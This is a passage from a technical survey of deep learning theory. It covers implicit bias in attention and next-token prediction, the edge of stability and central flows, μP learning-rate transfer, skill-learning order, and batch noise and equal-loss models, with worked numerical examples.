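Most of these results fix v in advance, which determines which token is optimal. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) trains the values and the attention logits together in a model where any token, or any mixture of tokens, could produce the right output. Under logistic loss, gradient flow still sends all the attention to one token. A token with more attention gets larger updates to its value, and a token whose value is better than average gains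 attention, so small early differences grow. The token that ends up with all the attention is the one whose value happened to align best with the target at the start.

In the same model, squared loss concentrates attention only partly, because the error disappears before the concentration is complete. Slower convergence leaves more time for concentration and produces sparser attention. In other models, squared loss can also make the weights grow without limit. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) examines a minimal attention model that has to find an earlier match for a token and copy what followed it. The paper proves, under assumptions specific to squared loss, that the key-query weights grow in proportion to log t and align with a max-margin solution, even though finite weights may solve the task exactly.

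### Next-token prediction in linear models

Classification theorems usually assume that each input has one correct label. In text, the same short context may come before "doctor" in one document and "lawyer" in another. A model does best by matching how often each token follows the context, and its average loss cannot fall below the entropy of the next token given the context. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, worked out what gradient descent does in this situation when each context has a fixed embedding vector h and only the final matrix that turns embeddings into logits is trainable.

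The weights split into two parts that behave differently:

W(t) ≈ W* + R(t) W_mm.

The first part, W*, is finite and makes the difference between the logits of any two tokens that occur after a context equal to the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies. The second part grows without limit, because softmax with finite weights gives every token a positive probability, even tokens that never occur after the context. Its direction, W_mm, is the smallest matrix that gives equal logits to all tokens seen after a context and puts them at least 1 above the logit of any token never seen there.

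Suppose that after a certain context x follows with probability 0.75, y with 0.25 and z never. Let the embedding be the single number 1, so that the weights and the logits are the same. The entropy is −0.75 ln 0.75 − 0.25 ln 0.25, or about 0.562. To match the frequencies, the logit of x has to exceed that of y by ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, about 1.10. The finite part is therefore (0.55, −0.55, 0). The growing part has the form (a, a, b) with a − b = 1, and the shortest such vector is (1/3, 1/3, −2/3). Adding R times the second vector to the first gives these results:

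| R | Probability of x | Probability of y | Probability of z | Loss | Angle between the weights and (1/3, 1/3, −2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.523 | 0.174 | 0.302 | 0.922 | 90° |
| 2 | 0.708 | 0.236 | 0.055 | 0.619 | 25° |
| 5 | 0.748 | 0.249 | 0.003 | 0.565 | 11° |
| 10 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.00002 | 0.562 | 5° |

The ratio of x to y stays at 3:1, while z gradually disappears. R grows roughly as the logarithm of training time, so going from R = 5 to R = 10 takes about 150 times as long as reaching R = 5. The limiting max-margin direction determines which tokens the model rules out but not how likely the others are, so the 3:1 ratio can't be recovered from the direction alone.

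With one context, all weights whose loss reaches the entropy give the same probabilities for that context, so the implicit bias affects only other contexts. Let the embedding of the training context be (1, 0) instead, and start all the weights at zero. The weights for the second coordinate then stay at zero, so a new context with embedding (0.5, 0.8) has logits exactly half as large as those of the training context. The odds of x against y fall from 3:1 to about 1.7:1. For a new context at (−1, 0), every logit changes sign, and once R is large the model predicts z almost with certainty, although z never appeared as a next token in training. How sensible the predictions are therefore depends on the embeddings of new contexts, which the theorem takes as given.

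A similar split appeared in the work on logistic regression with partly separable classes. Thrampoulidis notes that the earlier theorems do not yield this one directly, because they cover two classes or a single correct label per input. The new theorem also requires two conditions of its own, that some finite weights match all the frequencies at once and that some direction separates the tokens that occur from those that don't. Both hold whenever the embeddings are linearly independent and have more entries than there are distinct contexts. They can also hold with fewer entries, as in one of the paper's tests, which had three contexts, five words and two-dimensional embeddings. All the tests used synthetic data.

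This picture fits long contexts less well. Long contexts rarely repeat, so their recorded frequencies put all the probability on a single next token. That leaves no finite part to match, and in the limit the model memorizes the text. Single-pass pretraining stops far short of that limit. A language model that gives sensible probabilities after a new passage has generalized across similar contexts. The theorem assumes fixed embeddings, so it does not describe how the model learned which contexts are similar.

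### Uses in explaining what language models learn

Several papers have used these margin problems to explain particular behaviors. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) addresses why a model that learns a new fact also draws conclusions from it. Suppose the training data include the facts that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and that Raul lives in Paris. The matrix with W₂₂ missing applies almost directly if the columns stand for Alice and Raul and the rows for Paris and French, so that the missing entry links Raul to French. A model that minimizes the Frobenius norm leaves this entry at zero, while one that minimizes the nuclear norm fills it in, whether or not the connection is real. If the data instead included the fact that Alice codes in Java, the nuclear-norm model would predict that Raul does too.

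The relevant matrices here are the ones that compute values and turn them into outputs, not the key and query matrices. In a one-layer model with linear attention, Huang and co-workers found that training the output and value matrices separately produced such inferences, but training their product as one matrix did not, as the theory predicts. They also fine-tuned five pretrained models with 7 to 9 billion weights on statements about invented people. The training data gave a fact about every person but included the linked conclusion for only 20% of them. For the others, they ranked ten candidate answers by the model's probability, with rank 0 the most likely.

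With real pairs of cities and languages, the right conclusion had an average rank between 0.00 and 0.13. With four kinds of invented link, the averages ranged from 0.15 to 4.55. A random order would average 4.5, and a model that knew only which five candidates were of the right type would average 2. Most results were below 2, but Qwen-2-7B averaged 4.55 and 3.63 on two of the invented links. The experiments therefore support the prediction that models often extend arbitrary associations. They cannot show that separate matrices are the reason, because all five models have them.

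*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same nuclear-norm result. The reversal curse is the failure of a model trained on "Alice's husband is Bob" to answer who Bob's wife is. The analysis fixes attention at equal weights on the two input tokens, a name and a relation, and trains only the output and value matrices. It also sets the embeddings by hand, with "wife" as the exact negative of "husband". If the training data contains only the forward statements and the margin problem has a single solution, that solution gives the correct wife and all the other wives the same logit, so the model can only guess. Adding statements that map each name to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", makes the margin for the correct answer positive. A one-layer model trained on ten pairs of names learned weights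 that matched both predictions.

The results on a pretrained model were less clear-cut. Ma and co-workers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 100 random pairs. Accuracy on reversed questions stayed near zero with forward statements alone and rose to about 50% with the added data. The plain name statements did not work until the researchers rewrote half of them as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", which their theory treats as equivalent. Repeating each forward statement six times also helped considerably. Accuracy was near 100% when each name was a one-token number, about 50% for two-token names and 10% for three-token names. It also varied with weight decay, from 12% at a setting of 0.15 to 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45. The theory suggested a remedy that partly worked, which counts in its favor, but it did not predict the effects of wording and name length, which determined whether the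 remedy worked at all.

In some settings the attention logits should stop growing. *Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) analyzes continuous chain of thought, in which a model feeds its output vector back in as the next input without first turning it into a word. The task is to decide which of two nodes in a network of one-way links can be reached from a starting node. The analysis covers the second layer of a simplified two-layer model with linear attention and assumes that the first layer has already learned to copy the necessary information. It reduces the attention matrix to one number, the strength with which the model follows links out of the nodes reached so far.

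If the loss rewards every node reachable at the next step, this number grows at least as fast as log t. If it rewards only the next node on one demonstrated path, the number usually settles at a finite value, which lets the model keep several possible routes open at once. However, the number still grows without limit when the demonstrated node has at least as many incoming links from the nodes already reached as any other node has.

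The researchers compared this with a two-layer GPT-2-style model trained from scratch, which answered 96.2% of test questions correctly. The relevant difference in logits leveled off at about 60 after about 125 passes through the data, as predicted, and with a variant of the other loss it kept rising. The theory was less accurate for the final stage, when the model turns its thoughts into an answer. It predicts that two attention strengths grow without limit in a fixed ratio, the max-margin one, but in the experiment both leveled off after about five passes. Zhu and colleagues suggest that continued training of the earlier stage may interfere. The run also used weight decay, which the theory leaves out and which would also limit growth. In some runs, the signal for the candidate answers did not travel through the token the theory assumes.

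### How far the results reach

The proofs about attention cover one layer with one head (a single set of attention weights), or a second layer whose input is already in the right form. In a deep network, the benefit of attending to a token depends on the later layers, which change during training, so there is no fixed set of optimal tokens from which to define a margin problem. Even with a single nonlinear layer after attention, the lowest loss may require a mixture of tokens rather than a single one. Tarzanagh and colleagues propose that the weights then split into a growing part, which rules tokens out, and a finite part, which sets the mixture of those that remain. Their formula matched their simulations, but they did not prove it.

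The simplest guarantees of separability also assume small datasets. The one for attention needs token vectors with at least as many entries as there are training inputs, and the one for next-token prediction needs more entries than there are distinct contexts. Language models use vectors with thousands of entries and train on trillions of tokens. Weaker conditions may be enough, and Thrampoulidis points out that nonlinear layers could reduce the number of entries required. But neither paper shows that pretraining data meet these weaker conditions.

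None of the works discussed here compares the attention weights of a pretrained language model with the max-margin solution for its training data. Vasudeva and co-workers fine-tuned BERT, an older pretrained language model, and found that normalized steps sped up training about as much as Adam did. This result is relevant to the choice of step size but not to the direction of the weights.

In the closest check, Varre and colleagues compared two 7-billion-parameter language models that other researchers had matched in computation and training settings. One used softmax attention. The other used a sigmoid, which gives each token a weight between zero and one without forcing the weights to add up to one. Sigmoid attention had shown no comparable collapse in the small models. On random samples of text, the heads of the softmax model put a significantly larger share of their attention on a single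 token. This agrees with the theory's qualitative prediction, which was made for a far simpler model. The comparison does not test which token receives the most attention, and the theory does not give a figure for how concentrated a 7-billion-parameter model's attention should be after training.

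## Predictions about training that hold on realistic networks

The max-margin theorems describe a limit that the training of large models does not reach. Theorists have had more success predicting the course of training. The best example concerns sharpness, the maximum curvature of the loss. A short calculation gives the sharpness above which gradient descent becomes unstable, and on many realistic networks the sharpness rises to that value and stays near it.

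### The edge of stability

Consider a loss with a single weight, L(x) = ½Sx², whose curvature is S everywhere. The gradient is Sx, so one step of gradient descent with step size η gives

x_new = (1 − ηS)x.

If S lies between 0 and 2/η, the multiplier lies between −1 and 1, and x shrinks toward the minimum. If S is above 2/η, the multiplier is below −1, and each step lands on the other side of the minimum, farther away than before. For η = 0.01 the threshold is 200. At S = 190 the multiplier is −0.9, and fifty steps shrink x to about 0.5% of its starting value. At S = 210 it is −1.1, and fifty steps make x about 117 times as large. With many weights, the same calculation applies separately along each direction of curvature, so the sharpest direction determines whether gradient descent is stable.

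A neural network's loss is not quadratic, and its curvature changes as the weights move. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and co-workers found that the sharpness usually rises during training until it reaches 2/η, then hovers there while the loss keeps falling over the long run. They called the rise progressive sharpening and the regime that follows the edge of stability. This behavior violates the assumption in traditional analyses that the sharpness stays below 2/η throughout.

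Cohen, Damian and colleagues show this in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024), where they trained a Vision Transformer, an image network that uses attention, on part of CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01. The sharpness reached 200 at around step 2,900. The weights then oscillated along the sharpest direction by growing amounts, and the loss rose. But the sharpness fell back below 200, the oscillations subsided, and training did not diverge. Similar episodes followed for the rest of the run.

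A quadratic loss cannot explain the fall, because its curvature never changes. Damian and co-workers explained it in 2023 by including the next term of the expansion. Suppose the weights have swung a distance x from their average position w̄ along the sharpest direction u. The gradient there is approximately

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S,

where S is the sharpness at w̄ and ∇S is the gradient of the sharpness. The term xSu changes sign with every swing and averages out. The last term contains x², so it has the same sign on both sides, and each step moves the weights slightly toward lower sharpness. Larger swings push harder.

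The loss L(x, y) = ½yx² − y shows this feedback with two weights. The curvature in the x direction is y, and when x is small, raising y lowers the loss, so training increases the curvature. Each step changes y by η(1 − ½x²). With η = 0.01, x swings more and more widely once y passes 200. When x² exceeds 2, y falls. Once y is below 200, the swings shrink until x² drops below 2 and y climbs again. From x = 0.001 and y = 200, the first cycle takes y up to about 204 and down to about 196. Over any full cycle, x² must average 2 for y to return to its starting value.

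### Central flows

The same reasoning works for real networks. Instead of predicting each swing, Cohen and colleagues model the average path of the weights. When one direction is at the edge of stability, their "central flow" is

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)].

Without the second term this would be gradient flow. The second term is a penalty on sharpness, and σ² is the average squared size of the swings. Nobody has to fit σ² to the run, because only one value keeps the sharpness at 2/η:

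σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖²,

where the angle brackets denote a dot product. In the two-weight example the formula gives 2. A more general version covers several directions at once, which real networks need. In the Vision Transformer, a second direction reached the threshold at around step 3,600.

This is an implicit bias, since the loss has no term that penalizes sharpness. Raising the step size η from 0.01 to 0.02 has two separate effects. It doubles the speed of training and confines the average path to weights with a sharpness of at most 100 instead of 200.

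Cohen and colleagues tested the flow on six architectures, training each with both squared loss and cross-entropy. A convolutional network, a residual network and a Vision Transformer learned from part of CIFAR-10, while a recurrent network, a Transformer and a Mamba model (a newer design for sequences) learned to sort short lists. The flow and the optimizer started from the same weights and generally stayed close throughout training, much closer than the optimizer stayed to gradient flow. The flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the size of the swings, and the outputs of the network following the flow generally matched those of the network trained by the optimizer.

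The flow matched real training less closely with larger step sizes, after very large spikes, and in networks with ReLU units. It was often less accurate for cross-entropy than for squared loss. Very large step sizes sometimes made the real run diverge, which never happens under the flow. All the tests used small networks and the full dataset at every step, because computing the flow takes a lot of computation.

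This is a strong result by the standards of prediction set out earlier. The threshold is a number known before training starts, and the measurements could have contradicted it. However, the derivation assumes, based on experiments, that sharpness does not keep rising past 2/η, and it does not explain why sharpness rises in the first place. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) reports that the rise is greater with larger datasets, deeper networks and larger batches. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) proposes conditions for the rise, but Simon and colleagues still list a quantitative explanation for realistic networks as an open problem.

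The result mainly concerns the course of training. The flow can reproduce the network's outputs, but only by being computed step by step on the actual network and data, which takes more compute than training. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory gives the strength of the sharpness penalty but does not show how the penalty affects what the network learns.

A later paper, *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026), traces the threshold to a function of two successive weight settings, called the "edge coupling". Its stationary points are where gradient descent either stays still or alternates between two settings. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) derives the central flow from this function and extends it to momentum, Adam and AdamW (Adam with weight decay).

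### Sharpness in language models

Most studies of sharpness have used networks with around 10 million weights. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure that takes less computation. It is 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which the next step would raise the loss. Finding that learning rate takes five or six evaluations of the loss, and the result tracks the usual sharpness fairly well.

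For Adam, the relevant curvature is the one that remains after Adam has rescaled each weight's step. Kalra and colleagues give the threshold as

(2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁),

where γ is the weight decay and β₁ the momentum setting. At the common value β₁ = 0.9, momentum raises the threshold 19-fold. In GPT-style models trained on web text, the rescaled sharpness stayed at this threshold while the learning rate was constant and rose when the learning rate fell, as the formula predicts.

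They also measured public checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3. After an early drop, sharpness rose throughout 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and the shorter phase that followed. A falling learning rate raises the threshold, and the rate fell for almost all of that time, so the theory predicts the rise. This confirms the direction of the trend at a realistic scale but does not test a predicted value. Random batches complicate such a test because they can make the sharpness of the full loss misleading. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) instead uses a measure based on the direction of the random step.

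Kalra and colleagues also used their measure to estimate how large a fine-tuning step on a mixture of mathematics and web text could be before it raised the loss on other tasks. A mixture with about 70% web text allowed the largest step. When they trained on various mixtures for a billion tokens each, about 60% web text gave the best compromise between mathematics and general-knowledge scores. This forecast extended to benchmark scores, but it relied on measurements of that particular model, not on the stability threshold alone. Whether flatter solutions perform better in general is a separate question, and the evidence on it is mixed.

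### Learning-rate transfer

A developer can try many learning rates on a small model but not on a frontier model. Under the standard setup, the best learning rate falls as a network gets wider, so the small model's best value is too high for the large one. Greg Yang and co-workers introduced the maximal update parameterization, or μP, a set of scaling rules meant to correct for this.

The rules follow from how a unit adds up its inputs. At initialization the weights are random, so the terms partly cancel and their sum grows only as the square root of the number of inputs. An update depends on the inputs, so its effects on the terms tend to add up. If a unit has 1,000 inputs of size 1 and each weight moves by 0.001 in the matching direction, the output changes by 1. With 4,000 inputs it changes by 4. For Adam, μP therefore divides the hidden layers' learning rate by the factor the width has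 grown by, here 4, which brings the change back to 1.

Yang and co-workers tested Transformers of different widths and found that the best learning rate stayed nearly constant under μP. *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) reports that many developers of language models with published recipes have adopted variants of μP.

In the limit of infinite width, μP is the only scaling under which the signals in every layer keep changing by a meaningful amount. As Simon and colleagues point out, this infinite-width theory does not explain why the best learning rate settles so quickly at practical widths. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that the best learning rate converges to a nonzero constant as width grows, but *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) notes that the proof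 covers only linear networks. The 2026 paper also cites evidence that sharpness is consistent across widths under μP, which would help explain why the same learning rate remains suitable.

Kosson and colleagues found a more serious gap when they measured how well updates line up with inputs in LLaMA-style language models. μP's assumptions held only briefly at the start of training. After that, the advantage of updates over random weights in lining up with inputs no longer grew with width. A wider model then needs updates of the same size relative to its weights as a narrow one, but μP makes them smaller, a quarter as large for a model 16 times as wide.

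Weight decay corrects this. Once it balances the growth of the weights, the relative size of an update depends on the product of the learning rate and the decay coefficient. If developers raise the coefficient by the same factor by which μP lowers the learning rate, the product and the relative updates stay the same. Learning rates transferred well to a model with a billion weights trained on 20 billion tokens when this adjustment was made, but poorly when it wasn't. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) likewise reports that μP works mainly early in training unless developers adjust weight decay.

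Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP acts mostly as an extra warmup, a period of smaller steps at the start of training, and they were largely able to replace it with a stronger explicit warmup. Engineers can use the transferred learning rate whichever explanation is correct, but μP's success in practice is weak evidence for the assumptions that originally motivated it. μP also predicts only which setting will train well, not which function the network will learn.

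### The order in which language models learn

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, studied the order in which models learn skills, which is closer to behavior. They hypothesized that pretraining has an "implicit curriculum", in which different models acquire skills in a similar order and learn simple skills before combinations of them. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a word, forming a plural or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones, such as translating a word and then reversing its letters. They tested ten models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights, at about 20 points within the first trillion tokens of training.

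A task counted as learned when accuracy first passed 80%. The researchers compared the order of learning in all 45 pairs of models, using a rank correlation that equals 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81, even though some of the models had trained on very different data. The models learned copying early, followed by simple changes to words, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally harder reasoning.

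The evidence that models learn component tasks before the composite tasks that combine them is weaker. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than its components. In 19 it emerged before one component, and in 3 before both. The agreement between models also depends on using a fixed accuracy threshold. It dropped substantially when the researchers instead measured when each model reached a given fraction of its own best score.

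Liu and colleagues also predicted the learning curves of composite tasks they had held out. They extracted a vector for each task from the model's internal activations and estimated each held-out curve from the curves of tasks with similar vectors. The mean R², a measure of fit that is 1 for a perfect match, ranged from about 0.68 to 0.84 across models. But they extracted the vectors only from prompts that the model answered correctly, so the method requires a model that can already do the task and does not forecast new skills.

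The regularity in the order is an empirical finding. Liu and colleagues cite theory showing that simplified networks learn simpler patterns first, but they note that such work often doesn't define simplicity precisely and that its measures do not rank tasks. No calculation in the paper implies that copying should come before translation. Measurements of existing models still allow a testable forecast of the order in the next model of a similar kind.

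### The case for a mechanics of learning

Simon, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues see sharpness and learning-rate transfer as early parts of a general theory they call learning mechanics. They compare today's empirical laws with those of Kepler and Hooke, which scientists found by measurement and explained later. They also point to simplified networks with exact solutions, and to signs that networks with different architectures learn similar internal representations. They expect a theory to settle ten major open problems within a decade.

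One objection is that capable people have looked for such a theory for decades without finding it. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's practical success is recent, that many more researchers now work on it, and that other sciences also took decades. These are reasons to keep looking, but they give little reason to expect success. The edge of stability is better evidence that the search can succeed, since researchers had a quantitative account of it within four years of naming it.

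Skeptics also say that the systems theorists understand are much simpler than a language model. Proponents reply that theories of small parts can be useful long before anyone has a theory of the whole, and they cite learning-rate scaling as one example. Kosson and colleagues' results complicate that example by showing that a rule can be useful even when the theory behind it describes only the start of training.

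Others argue that the field needs a theory of data instead, but Simon and colleagues answer that it needs both. Scaling laws show why, since many researchers believe that their exponents depend largely on structure in the data, though the architecture and optimizer may matter too. Simon and colleagues call predicting these exponents in advance a decisive test for any theory of scaling, but concede that no theory yet does so reliably.

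They also consider the objection that AI will understand itself before people do. They think AI working alone is unlikely to suddenly solve deep learning theory, and add that people who oversee AI will need a theory they can follow. The first point is a forecast about AI research, but the second would still apply if an AI found the theory.

The most relevant objection to predicting behavior this way is that a theory of weights and gradients is too fine-grained to show what a model will do. Simon and colleagues concede that learning mechanics is the level of study farthest from model psychology, and they hope that research on internal mechanisms will connect the two. They list how curvature affects the features a network learns as an open problem. Researchers have not yet established that link or the one from features to goals, so they cannot yet use sharpness to predict which goals a model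 will have.

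## Experiments on single-pass training and on models with equal loss

Much of the theory of implicit bias tries to explain why networks that could overfit their training data usually generalize. That question mostly doesn't arise in single-pass training, because each batch is new. The loss on a batch therefore estimates the loss on unseen text, and memorizing earlier batches does little to lower it. Training could still produce models that have a similar loss but differ in other ways. Researchers have looked for such differences by varying the randomness in training and comparing the loss, and by comparing models with the same loss.

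### Batch size and gradient noise

Gradient noise is the difference between the gradient on a random batch and the average gradient over all the data. Its variance is inversely proportional to the batch size, so batches of 64 examples give eight times the variance of batches of 512. Many earlier papers found the noise useful, because small batches led to flatter solutions that often generalized better.

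Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, point out that the networks in those papers were trained on the same data many times. They compared single-pass training on a large dataset with repeated training on a small part of it, using three networks. They trained ResNet-18, an image network, on CIFAR-5m, a synthetic version of CIFAR-10 with 5 million images, and on 50,000 of those images. For ConvNext-T, a newer image network, they used the ImageNet photographs and a tenth of them. For GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights, they used the web text in C4 and about 100 million tokens of it.

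With repeated data, the large-batch runs led at first and then leveled off, and the small-batch runs overtook them. In a single pass, the large-batch runs stayed ahead when compared by number of training steps. When compared by number of examples, small batches did better on CIFAR-5m because they get more steps out of the same data, but Vyas and colleagues treat this as a saving in computation, not as a sign that small batches lead to a better solution. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining* (2026) likewise reports that small-batch training fell behind large-batch training in language models with 600 million and 1 billion weights.

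### The golden path

There are two ways to explain why noise hurts in a single pass. Noise might send training into a different and worse region, which Vyas and colleagues call a fork in the road. Or all runs might roughly follow the route gradient descent would take without noise, which they call the golden path, with small-batch runs straying around it.

A loss with one weight, ½x², shows how the golden path would look. With step size 0.1, a noisy step gives

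x_new = 0.9x − 0.1ξ,

where ξ is random with mean 0 and variance 1. Averaged over many runs, x follows gradient descent exactly. In any single run it keeps jittering, with a variance that settles at 0.01/(1 − 0.81), or about 0.053, and this keeps the average loss about 0.026 above the minimum. Batches eight times as large reduce the excess to about 0.003, and a run that switches to them gets nearly all of the improvement within 20 steps. Vyas and colleagues prove a general version of this for quadratic losses.

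A network's loss isn't quadratic, so they tested the idea by switching batch size partway through training. After 2,880 steps, 60% of the run, they raised GPT-2-small's batch size from 64 to 512. The loss dropped sharply and then followed the curve of a model trained at 512 from the start, shifted later in time. The small batches had therefore delayed progress without trapping the model in a worse region. Switching from 512 to 64 made the loss jump and then follow a shifted version of the small-batch curve. ResNet-18 behaved the same way on CIFAR-5m, except that the curves matched without a shift.

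Because equal loss doesn't guarantee equal predictions, the researchers also compared the models' predicted probabilities on test data. They used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two models' probabilities. If one model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and another gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the distance is 0.2. Shortly after a model switched to large batches, its distance from a large-batch model with the same loss was about the same as the distance between two large-batch models with different random starts. On CIFAR-5m, the result also held when all the runs began from identical weights.

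These experiments are good evidence that batch noise has little lasting effect on loss or on average predictions. They don't show that implicit bias as a whole is unimportant in single-pass training, because each comparison kept the architecture, initialization and type of optimizer the same. A little weight decay lowered the test loss on CIFAR-5m even in a single pass, so an explicit penalty could still help. The language runs used no weight decay, and the "single-pass" ImageNet run was ten passes with randomly altered images. A difference confined to rare or unfamiliar inputs would also barely change an average over ordinary test data.

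### Different models with the same loss

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict a hidden token from the rest of a sentence, then measured how useful the models were for other tasks. To make the losses equal, they needed data for which the lowest possible loss is known and achievable, so they generated artificial text from random grammars, from hidden Markov models (in which an unseen state determines each token) and from an existing language model restricted to 2,000 tokens. Because they could generate unlimited text, overfitting did not affect the results.

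Their models ranged from 2 million to 730 million weights. They obtained models with nearly equal loss but different usefulness in three ways:

- They kept training after the loss had stopped falling, and accuracy on other tasks continued to rise.
- They made the model larger. Accuracy rose by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points on the three kinds of text.
- They added a training objective designed to spoil performance on other tasks while leaving the pretraining loss alone.

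They usually measured usefulness with a linear probe, which freezes the model and trains only a new output layer on its internal representations. They also considered a lookup table, a hypothetical model whose representation of a sentence is just the list of correct probabilities. On the grammar data, with 235 million weights for the two trained models, the results were:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
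|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the spoiling objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the lowest possible loss but the worst accuracy, so good predictions don't guarantee useful representations. Ordinary training tended to find better representations than were needed to reach the same loss. The spoiled model shows only that worse solutions exist, because nobody would train a model that way by accident. Longer training and larger models are closer to choices developers make.

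The differences between the models corresponded to differences in flatness. Liu and colleagues measured flatness with the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature in all directions, not only the steepest. The trace was 8.0 for the ordinary model and 19.3 for the spoiled one. Among grammar models with almost the same loss, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as model size increased, while probe accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

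They also explain how single-pass training could favor flat solutions. Text is partly unpredictable, so individual batches keep pushing the weights around even at the lowest possible loss. At such a point the noise is strongest where the loss is steepest, and the resulting jitter slowly moves the weights along the set of best solutions toward a smaller trace. The mechanism resembles the one at the edge of stability, except that random batches cause the swings. For batch size B, the drift is

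dθ/dt = −(1/4B) ∇Tr(H),

with the gradient taken along the set of best solutions. One unit of t takes 1/η² steps, or a million steps at η = 0.001.

In a toy language of matching brackets, Liu and colleagues prove that the flattest solution counts brackets and transfers perfectly to a related task, while sharper solutions fit the pretraining task with random features. Their larger experiments support the link between flatness and transfer but not this cause. The theorem covers plain stochastic gradient descent with very small steps, but the experiments used AdamW with batches of 4,096. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the computation to reach the lowest possible loss on real text.

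### Nexus

In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested equal-loss models with up to 3 billion weights on more realistic data. They designed a training procedure to produce a bias they expected to help. A pretraining mix has many sources, such as code, mathematics and general text, and each has its own best weights near the trained model. The total loss can be the same whether these sets of weights are close together or far apart. If they are close, the best weights for a new but similar task should be nearby too.

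In a simplified model with K sources and quadratic losses that all have curvature a, the expected loss on a new task exceeds the training loss by aσ²/K, where σ² measures the spread of the sources' best weights. Lower curvature therefore narrows this gap, but the benefit shrinks as K grows and depends on the new task coming from the same distribution as the training sources.

Nexus reduces the spread indirectly, by making the gradients of different batches point in more similar directions. It takes small steps on several batches in turn, using a temporary copy of the model, and passes the total movement to AdamW as if it were a gradient. Suppose two batches have gradients g₁ and g₂, and the copy takes a step of size γ on the first. The second gradient is then approximately

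g₂ − γH₂g₁,

where H₂ is the second batch's matrix of curvatures. Averaged over both orders, the extra term equals −½γ∇(g₁·g₂). Following the combined gradient downhill therefore also increases g₁·g₂, the agreement between the batches. Nexus normalizes each step, so it increases the cosine of the angle between gradients and not their size.

At 3 billion weights, the pretraining loss was 1.606 with AdamW alone and 1.602 with Nexus. Nexus raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 37.1% to 40.3%, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 44% to 59%. The average gain grew with model size, from 0.8 percentage points at the smallest scale to 3.2 at the largest.

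The large gain on GSM8K is less robust than the average gain. When Chen and colleagues used a cosine learning-rate schedule, AdamW scored 60% on GSM8K and Nexus 59%, though the average still improved by 2.4 points. The proposed explanation also fits GSM8K imperfectly. The distance to the best weights for that benchmark shrank by about 3%, but the agreement between its gradient and the pretraining gradient fell. The experiment shows that changing the training procedure can improve transfer at nearly equal loss. It doesn't show that ordinary optimizers differ in this way, and in the same paper AdamW and Muon had almost the same downstream loss at any given pretraining loss.

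### Reconciling the two findings

Both findings can be true because the golden-path experiments vary the noise and measure the loss, while the equal-loss experiments hold the loss fixed and measure transfer. The comparison of predictions covered only outputs on familiar data, so it doesn't rule out differences in transfer. A lookup table and a good language model could agree on all of those outputs and still have very different representations.

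The theorem on flatness is in some tension with the golden-path experiments, because it implies that batch noise matters even with fresh data and that models trained with smaller batches drift faster. But this drift is slow and begins only after the loss has reached its minimum. The golden-path language runs lasted about 4,800 steps, far too few for such a drift by the estimate above, although that estimate is rough because those runs used Adam.

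A direct test would vary the batch size in single-pass training, match the models on loss and then compare transfer. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) comes fairly close. A run whose batch size grew during training took 43% fewer steps than a run with constant small batches and ended with a loss 0.005 lower, with no sign of worse performance on downstream tasks. If small batches had a large benefit for transfer that didn't show up in the loss, the run with growing batches should have lost some of that benefit.

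### Flatness and fine-tuning

Flatness may also matter for a simpler reason. Fine-tuning moves the weights, and the same movement does more damage where the pretraining loss curves steeply. If fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ, the pretraining loss rises by roughly

½ ΔᵀHΔ = ½ ‖Δ‖² κ,

where κ is the curvature in the direction of the movement. A movement of length 2 raises the loss by 0.2 if κ is 0.1, but by only 0.04 if κ is 0.02. This cannot explain the linear-probe results, because a probe leaves the model's weights alone.

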